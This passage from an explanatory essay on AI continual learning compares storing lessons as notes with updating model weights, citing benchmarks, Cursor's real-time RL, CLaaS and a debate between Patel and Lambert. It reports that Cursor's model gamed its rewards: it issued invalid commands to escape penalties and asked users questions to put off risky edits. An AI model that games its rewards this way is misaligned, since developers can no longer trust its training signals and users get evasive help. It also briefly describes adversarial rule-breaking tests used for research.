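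The results on changed facts depended heavily on the data. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. But many of the supposed changes on Wikipedia were only changes in format. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers. SDFT's score on unchanged facts then showed no visible drop, but it didn't learn the changed facts either. Only GRPO and SDPO clearly improved, from around 0.17 before training to about 0.22, so they still got most of the facts wrong.

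The share-price results are also uncertain. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years, but the test had only about 50 reports per year. With only one future year left to test, chance would typically move the score by about 7 percentage points.

On three-step email tasks, ACE raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. After SFT on a stronger agent's successful attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from zero to 40.0%. These results don't show which method is better, because the models and the sources of the lessons differed. On ten-step tasks, the success rate was close to zero with ACE and 6.7% with SFT.

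*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that changing prompts is not enough in most of these settings. That seems right for this model, but a larger one might use written lessons much better. The methods that changed all the weights also had only about 16 training steps per stage, so longer training might have helped them.

### Systems that learn from use

Some companies already update their models from what users do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Tab model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025).

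Cursor now uses a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version and releases it if the results are good.

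The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. In tests that compared versions on real users, the improvements were modest. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

The model also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases.

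A method like this would probably not pick up the Monday lesson. Jackson and colleagues explain that the rewards are noisy and that training needs a lot of data to make progress, so data from one company's server would have little effect. They are looking into versions for particular organisations.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) was designed for much less data. It stored an agent's recent attempts, used them to train a LoRA module, and loaded the new module while the agent kept working. Updates ran whenever enough examples had arrived. Because the agent had only one chance at each situation, each attempt could contribute to as many as 50 updates.

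They tested this on 100 simulated conversations in which another model tried to make Qwen3-8B break its rules. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved.

| Method | Success on conversations it hadn't reached yet | Final success on all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
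| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The final scores include conversations the model had trained on, so the middle column is better evidence of general learning. Self-distillation also did far better in that column than putting earlier examples in the context. This is the clearest result here in favour of changing the weights, but it comes from one kind of task and one small model. A model that is better at using its context might have learned more from the examples.

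### Whether expertise has to enter the weights

In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel imagines a music school where each student tries the saxophone once, writes notes for the next beginner and leaves. However good the notes become, no beginner will play well at the first attempt. He expects many workplace skills to be similarly hard to learn from notes alone.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes a related argument from psychology. Experts remember more examples than beginners, but they have also reorganised what they know, which requires lasting changes in the brain. The paper calls an agent that only collects notes a "frozen novice", however many notes it has, but accepts that better notes can still improve its work.

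*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a model's loss of everything it learned in its context to amnesia. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because an agent with notes has almost the opposite problem from HM, the patient described earlier. HM could learn new skills through practice but had great difficulty remembering new events, while the agent can look up what happened but gains no lasting skill from practice.

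Some companies are trying to store lessons in the weights. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* introduces Engram, a start-up that wants to train a team's knowledge directly into a model, so that the model has as much knowledge of the company as an employee who has worked there for several years.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He expects larger and better systems to eventually do something indistinguishable from human learning. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* takes a middle position, that memory, adapters and occasional retraining may be enough for an assistant to learn someone's preferences, but not for radical changes.

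Progress in 2026 gives Lambert's side some support. Developers still mostly released models with fixed weights, yet METR found that leading models could complete longer and longer tasks, and Williams reported that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematics is largely public, so a new model can learn it before release. Patel is more concerned with knowledge that belongs to one workplace and never reaches the developer.

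The saxophone example also slightly understates how useful notes are, because each student starts as a complete beginner. A coding agent can already program well at the start of every session, so it needs only a one-sentence note that the server fails on Mondays. Notes probably work well for lessons that are easy to put into words and build on something the model can already do. They are less promising for an unfamiliar skill that takes practice, or for the many small judgements that an experienced employee can't fully explain.

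A fair test would give two copies of a leading model the same months of experience, with one storing lessons in notes and the other in its weights. The existing comparisons used small models and much shorter periods.

### Notes and network size

An agent's stored notes can grow from a thousand pages to a billion without adding parameters to its network. If agents keep most lessons in notes, more experience doesn't directly require a larger network.

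The evidence is mixed on whether a larger network uses its notes better. On Continual Learning Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% from its full history, while the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. The developers don't publish these models' sizes, and the models differ in other ways.

Lessons stored in the weights take up capacity. Suppose a company's agents produce a billion tokens of useful records a year. At 3 bits per token and 2 bits per parameter, the rough figures used earlier, storing them all would take 1.5 billion parameters, a small part of a trillion-parameter network. But a shared network that learned from a thousand such companies would need 1.5 trillion parameters for each year of records. These are upper estimates, since many records would repeat each other and a network doesn't have to memorise every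 detail to learn from them.

One company's experience is therefore a weak reason to train a larger network, though pooled experience could be a strong one. The Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that combining what many copies have learned may be technically harder than updating one user's weights. Cursor avoids this by training a single model on everyone's interactions, but Jackson and colleagues don't compare models of different sizes. It is still unknown how quickly the best network size would grow as such a system learned from more users.
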